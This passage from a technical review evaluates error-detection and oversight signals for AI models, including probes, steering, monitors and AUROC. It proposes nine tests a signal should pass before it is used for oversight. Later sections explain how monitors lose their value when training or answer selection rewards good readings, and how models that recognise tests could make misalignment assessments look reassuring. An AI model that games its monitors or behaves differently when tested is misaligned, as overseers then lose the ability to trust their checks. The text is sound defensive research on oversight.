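where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the average hidden states of true and false statements, $\Sigma$ describes how the states vary within each group, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ corrects for this variation, and a very large one leaves just $\Delta\mu$. In all three models, the best probe separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while $\Delta\mu$ scored much lower. For steering the order was reversed. The best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of $\Delta\mu$ when both disturbed unrelated text equally.

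This can't explain the failure in the study by Roy and colleagues, because they already steered along a difference of averages. A result of exactly zero is also surprising, because in the experiment with 4,000 factual questions, even random pushes corrected 6% to 9% of the errors for which the model had a correct answer among its samples. The pushes in the seven-model study may have been too weak to change many answers, or so strong that they garbled the text.

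Steering can change other behaviour more easily than it corrects facts. When Sadeghi and Becker steered the models towards "unknown", the share of errors that became "I don't know" rose by 18 to 44 percentage points for inconsistent errors, but by only 2 to 5 points for errors the model repeated consistently. When Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of their hallucination neurons by up to three, the models generally accepted false premises, gave in to mistaken objections and followed harmful instructions more often. The neurons affect how readily a model complies, but these tests don't show that turning them down makes factual answers correct.

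Conversely, part of a hidden state can control a model's verdict but be a poor signal of whether that verdict is right. Campos and colleagues searched for a small part of the hidden state that transfers a model's verdict on a program when copied from one input to another. In three layers of gpt-oss, copying this part transferred the verdict in 91% to 95% of cases. But a probe on the same part predicted whether the verdict was right with an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new programming language. For Qwen3-Coder, however, a similar search produced the study's best signal for new languages, with an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.668 for an ordinary probe.

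## Tests a signal should pass before it is used for oversight

Trained probes did well in some comparisons, but several lost their advantage when the programming language, the benchmark or the baseline changed. One good AUROC is therefore weak evidence for a probe or any other signal. The table lists nine tests in the order a team would run them, along with the problem each test rules out and an example of that problem from the earlier sections.

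| Test | What it rules out | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the hypothesis, layer and measure in advance | A lucky pick from many attempts | Geometry scores reported for the best of 32 layers |
| 2. Check the correctness labels | A signal that predicts marking errors | Hallucination detectors scored by word overlap |
| 3. Measure discrimination on single answers, with an interval | A relation that is absent or too uncertain | Sharp visual attention |
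| 4. Replace what the model learned | A signal that comes from the input or the probe | Guided Backpropagation maps |
| 5. Compare with cheap baselines | Information that costs less elsewhere | Agent monitors that lost to always naming the last step |
| 6. Match on topic, length, position and question | A confound | The coding-error warning that reflected token position |
| 7. Add the signal to existing confidence | Information that is already available | Saliency maps for chest X-rays |
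| 8. Build counterexamples | A cue that merely accompanies the real thing | "Reasoning" features that respond to "wait" |
| 9. Freeze everything and test elsewhere | A relation that holds in only one dataset | The X-ray error detector that got worse in Hanoi |

### The plan and the labels

A written plan helps researchers avoid choosing a result because it looks good. Cacioli trained linear probes on Gemma 3 4B at six combinations of layer and token, and their AUROCs ranged from 0.619 to 0.837. The main probe scored 0.805, so reporting the best one instead would have inflated the result. The plan for training the model's stated confidence also included a stopping rule. The planned version failed, so the later version that worked counts as exploratory until someone repeats it.

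To check the labels, people should mark a random sample of answers by hand, including answers that the automatic scoring marked right. The label must also describe what the signal is supposed to detect. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) criticises a line of research that aims to catch an image classifier's errors but tests whether a signal detects unfamiliar images.

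Suppose a classifier sorts photos into apes and bears, and it correctly labels an ape of a species it has never seen. A signal that flags this photo gives a false alarm, but the usual test counts the flag as a success. If the classifier mistakes an ape of a familiar species for a bear and the signal does not flag the photo, the test counts the missing flag as a success too.

### Discrimination, and whether the model produces it

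The third test is the signal's AUROC on individual answers. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 measured on 1,000 answers has a 95% interval of about ±0.03 if half the answers are wrong, and about ±0.08 if only 50 are wrong.

The fourth test checks whether the result depends on what the model has learned. For a saliency map, researchers can replace the model's weights with random numbers and see whether the map changes. A probe needs a further check because it is also trained and may have learned the task without much help from the hidden states.

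Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random part of speech, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

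$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}.$$

A small neural network reached 97.3% accuracy on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of only 4.5 points. A linear probe was almost as accurate on the real task, at 97.2%, but reached only 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4).

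Researchers disagree about how to build such controls. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for them but objects that the random task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that probes a model through prompts reached 74.5% on a control task, which by that measure made it the least selective method in the comparison. Another experiment in the paper had pointed to the opposite conclusion, so the paper questions the assumption that success on a random task comes only from the probe.

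Control tasks remain in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes. But control tasks need adapting to test a correctness probe. If every question gets its own random label, memorising the labels can't help on new questions, and the control probe will score about 0.5 whatever the real probe has learned. The random labels must depend on something that recurs in the test data, such as topic or token position.

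*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether its probes rely on position alone. The probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed, which happens more often with states from early in the text. One control gives all states at the same position a single random label, to measure how much a probe can gain by recognising the position. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position unchanged. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat the second control, so position alone can't explain their performance. The average AUROC difference was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

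### Cheap baselines, matching and added value

Simple baselines can be hard to beat. Jaeger and colleagues compared methods from several research fields with one such baseline, the probability that an image classifier gives its chosen class. They used six sets of images and many kinds of distribution shift, including blurred pictures and unfamiliar subclasses. No method beat this probability, or its average over repeated runs, across the whole range.

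They measured performance by the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which is the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better. The five answers in the first section have an AURC of about 20%.

One of the methods, ConfidNet, adds a component trained to estimate how much probability the classifier gives to the correct class. It did slightly better than the simple probability on biomedical images that differed from the training data (an AURC of 13.2% versus 14.3%, where lower is better), but much worse on wildlife-camera photos similar to the training data (14.3% versus 6.2%). A researcher who tested only on the biomedical images would have recommended ConfidNet.

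The baseline also has to be computed with enough numerical precision. Computers can round probabilities very close to 1 to exactly 1, so answers with different probabilities tie. For a vision transformer on small photographs, Jaeger and colleagues found that such rounding affected 82% of the predictions at the usual 32-bit precision. Using 64 bits raised the baseline's AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949. A new signal with an AUROC of 0.90 would therefore have beaten the baseline only because of the rounding.

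For the sixth test, researchers compare right and wrong answers matched by topic, length, token position or question. Matching shows whether the signal contains anything beyond these factors, but it can remove useful information. If long answers are wrong more often, a signal that tracks length is useful to someone who can't measure length another way. A study should therefore report the AUROC with and without matching.

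The seventh test measures how much the signal adds to the confidence signals already available, as the X-ray study did for saliency maps. A signal with a high AUROC can still add nothing if it repeats the information in token probability.

### Counterexamples and frozen transfer

Ordinary test data may contain few cases in which a suspected cue, such as answer length, wrongly predicts whether an answer is correct, so researchers have to add more. Suppose 80% of a model's wrong answers are long but only 20% of its right ones are. A detector that flags long answers as wrong has an AUROC of 0.80. If researchers assemble a second test set mostly from short wrong answers and long right ones, so that the proportions are reversed, the same detector scores 0.20. A signal that tracks correctness itself would score about the same on both sets.

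For the last test, the researchers apply the signal to a new setting without refitting its direction or threshold. They have to keep the old threshold because it can stop working even when the AUROC stays the same. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, and both groups' warning scores follow normal distributions with the same spread. In the new setting, every score is 0.6 standard deviations higher. The AUROC is unchanged because the answers are still in the same order, but the monitor now flags 25% of right answers and 93% of wrong ones. A company that planned its staffing around the old rate would have to check more than twice as many false alarms.

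### From a good AUROC to a usable monitor

The share of flags that are false alarms depends heavily on how rare errors are. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 10% of right ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it catches 80 errors, misses 20 and raises 90 false alarms, so nearly half of its flags are correct. If only 10 are wrong, it catches 8, misses 2 and raises 99 false alarms, so only about one flag in 13 is correct.

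In general, if a share $\pi$ of answers is wrong, and the monitor flags a share $s$ of wrong answers and a share $f$ of right ones, the share of flags that point to an error is

$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

If 1% of answers are wrong and a signal catches 80% of them, $f$, the share of right answers it flags, must be about 0.8% for half of its flags to be justified. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low, a team would need to test the signal on about 370 right answers and get no false alarms.

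A monitor with 99 false alarms can still be useful, depending on what happens after it flags an answer. If a person can check an answer in a minute, checking the 107 flagged answers takes under two hours and finds 8 of the 10 errors. Checking 107 answers at random would find about one. But if every flag stops an AI agent in the middle of a task, the 99 needless interruptions may do more harm than the errors.

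This monitor's AUROC is 0.85 whether 100 answers are wrong or 10, so it doesn't show which of these situations a user will face. Very different monitors can also have the same AUROC. The table shows the results of applying three such monitors to 1,000 answers, 10 of which are wrong.

| Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | AUROC | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 0.85 | 7 | 0 |
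| 80% | 10% | 0.85 | 8 | 99 |
| 100% | 30% | 0.85 | 10 | 297 |

AUROC alone can also mislead when a method changes the model's answers. On two sets of small photographs, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than a method that averages 50 runs of the classifier with random units switched off. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and on the harder set it left fewer undetected errors overall, with an AURC of 6.7% compared with 7.3% for ConfidNet. Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC as the main measure for this reason.

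AURC has a weakness because it averages over levels of coverage that a particular user may never choose. When Cacioli trained Gemma on confidence targets that included low values, its AURC improved from 0.377 to 0.309, but its error rate over all answers rose from 42.8% to 50.3%. The original model is better for someone who needs an answer to every question, though someone who can discard doubtful answers may prefer the trained one. Jaeger and colleagues accept that some uses require a measurement at one chosen level of coverage.

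### Evidence for each use

A researcher looking for ideas can use a signal that has passed few of these tests, because a false lead wastes only the time spent checking it. The saliency map that highlighted a source tag on horse photos was a useful lead because the researchers then removed the tag and measured the effect. Researchers should still report how many maps or features they looked at before finding an interesting one.

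A signal meant to help a human reviewer needs a test with reviewers. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose a framework for explanations in medical devices. All four authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration, although the framework is a research proposal and not a regulation. It has four criteria, which developers should test in this order:

- Consistency: the explanation stays similar when the image changes slightly.
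- Plausibility: the explanation agrees with what an expert would point to.
- Fidelity: the explanation reflects how the model reached its output.
- Usefulness: medical professionals work better or faster with the explanation.

Developers can test the first three on stored data and discard poor methods before recruiting any doctors. Lago and colleagues tested two kinds of heatmap this way on 150 synthetic mammograms with known lesion positions. The heatmaps changed noticeably with the X-ray dose and the angle of the image, even though the model's accuracy was stable.

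The framework sets no pass marks because Lago and colleagues think each application needs its own. For error detection, a bigger gap is that the first three criteria don't compare right outputs with wrong ones, so a heatmap could meet all three and look just as convincing when the model is wrong. Only the usefulness study could reveal this, and only if it includes enough of the model's mistakes.

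Checking whether a heatmap is plausible before checking whether it is faithful can hide a flaw in the classifier. Lago and colleagues describe a classifier that relies on patient information printed in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights this text would be faithful but implausible. A developer who rejects it as implausible would lose the evidence that the classifier is flawed.

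The tests for fidelity are in dispute. A common one removes the most highlighted parts of an image first and measures how quickly the model's confidence falls. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) ran this test on 116 breast scans, removing patches in different ways. The score is the average confidence during the removal, so lower is better. When they painted patches black, the HiResCAM method scored 0.358, no better than removing patches in random order (0.355). When they blocked the model's attention to the patches instead, HiResCAM scored 0.417, clearly better than random order (0.512). Painted squares are unlike anything in a normal scan, so they can disturb the model wherever they appear. If a study reports only one way of removing patches, readers can't tell whether its ranking would hold under another.

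Automatic abstention needs stronger evidence because nobody reviews the answers the program accepts. The test should measure the error rate among accepted answers at the frozen threshold, using questions like those the system will receive. Suppose a hospital wants at most 1% of accepted answers to be wrong. If a check of 300 accepted answers finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 1%. A single error raises that limit to about 1.6%, and the hospital would need a larger sample. The hospital also has to check each type of question separately.

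The most demanding use of a signal is to support a claim that a model is safe. The evidence for such a claim is usually an absence of warnings, which is reassuring only if the methods would have produced a warning in a dangerous model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend. Three members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October.

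In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

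In the terms used for signals, the reviewers found that evidence of discrimination was missing. If the methods would report a low risk for safe and dangerous models alike, their verdict has an AUROC of 0.5, even when it happens to be true. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their own review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

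A similar problem arises when a test becomes too easy. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether its models could automate AI research had saturated, so scores could hardly rise further. Such a test can't distinguish a model just below a danger threshold from one well above it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

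### Signals that training rewards

A signal that passes every test can stop working if developers later train the model to produce good readings. Suppose a signal reads "trustworthy" for 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, which gives an AUROC of 0.80. Training that rewards trustworthy readings may reduce the model's mistakes, or it may change whatever produces the reading and leave the mistakes in place. If every answer, right or wrong, ends up with a trustworthy reading, the AUROC falls to 0.5, but someone watching only the signal would think the model had improved.

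In Cacioli's experiment, training on targets that were almost all high-confidence made the ratings less informative, while adding low-confidence targets made them more informative. So training can improve a signal when the targets depend on correctness, but training that only pushes the signal upwards doesn't reward keeping it informative.

Selecting answers by their readings has a similar effect, even without training. If a monitor catches 80% of errors and its misses are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten wrong answers gets through. The catch rate measured on single answers is therefore misleading when a program keeps trying until the monitor accepts an answer.

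Developers can reduce the problem by keeping the signal out of training and selection, and by repeating the tests with fresh labels after each update. Keeping the signal separate does not fully protect it, because it may still change along with a signal that training rewards if both depend on the same internal states.

### Combining imperfect signals

No signal in the earlier sections catches every error, but several weak ones can work well together if they make different mistakes. Suppose two monitors each catch 80% of errors and flag 10% of right answers, and their flags are independent among right answers and among wrong ones. Requiring both monitors to flag an answer catches 64% of errors and flags 1% of right answers. In 1,000 answers with 10 errors, that means about 6 errors caught and 10 false alarms, compared with 8 and 99 for one monitor. Accepting a flag from either monitor catches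 96% of errors but raises about 188 false alarms.

These gains disappear if both monitors respond to the same thing, such as length, because they then flag the same answers. Combining them still gives 8 catches and 99 false alarms. The useful measurement is how many of the first monitor's missed errors the second one catches. If 10% of answers are wrong and the first monitor misses 20% of those errors, a team needs 5,000 labelled answers to get 100 missed errors for this test.

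A combination of signals must also pass the tests as a single signal, with its weights frozen. Averaging stated confidence with self-consistency improved error detection in mathematics, but combining two confidence signals made error detection slightly worse for one X-ray classifier in Hanoi. A check that works differently, such as running a program's tests, is more likely than a second statistic from the same hidden states to catch what the other signals miss.

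Safety arguments combine evidence in the same way. One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's report is that serious, widespread, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Four supporting claims draw on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how the models were trained, and an assessment of their behaviour. Each supports only the weaker conclusion that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

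Suppose each of the four lines of evidence had a 30% chance of looking reassuring for a misaligned model. If they failed independently, all four would look reassuring only 0.8% of the time. If they all failed for the same reason, the figure would still be 30%. One possible shared reason, which Anthropic lists among the limitations, is that models may recognise when they are being tested more often than the company believes. This could distort the behavioural assessment, and the record of earlier models if that record relies on similar tests. Running all the methods on the same deliberately misaligned models would give a direct estimate of how often the methods fail together.
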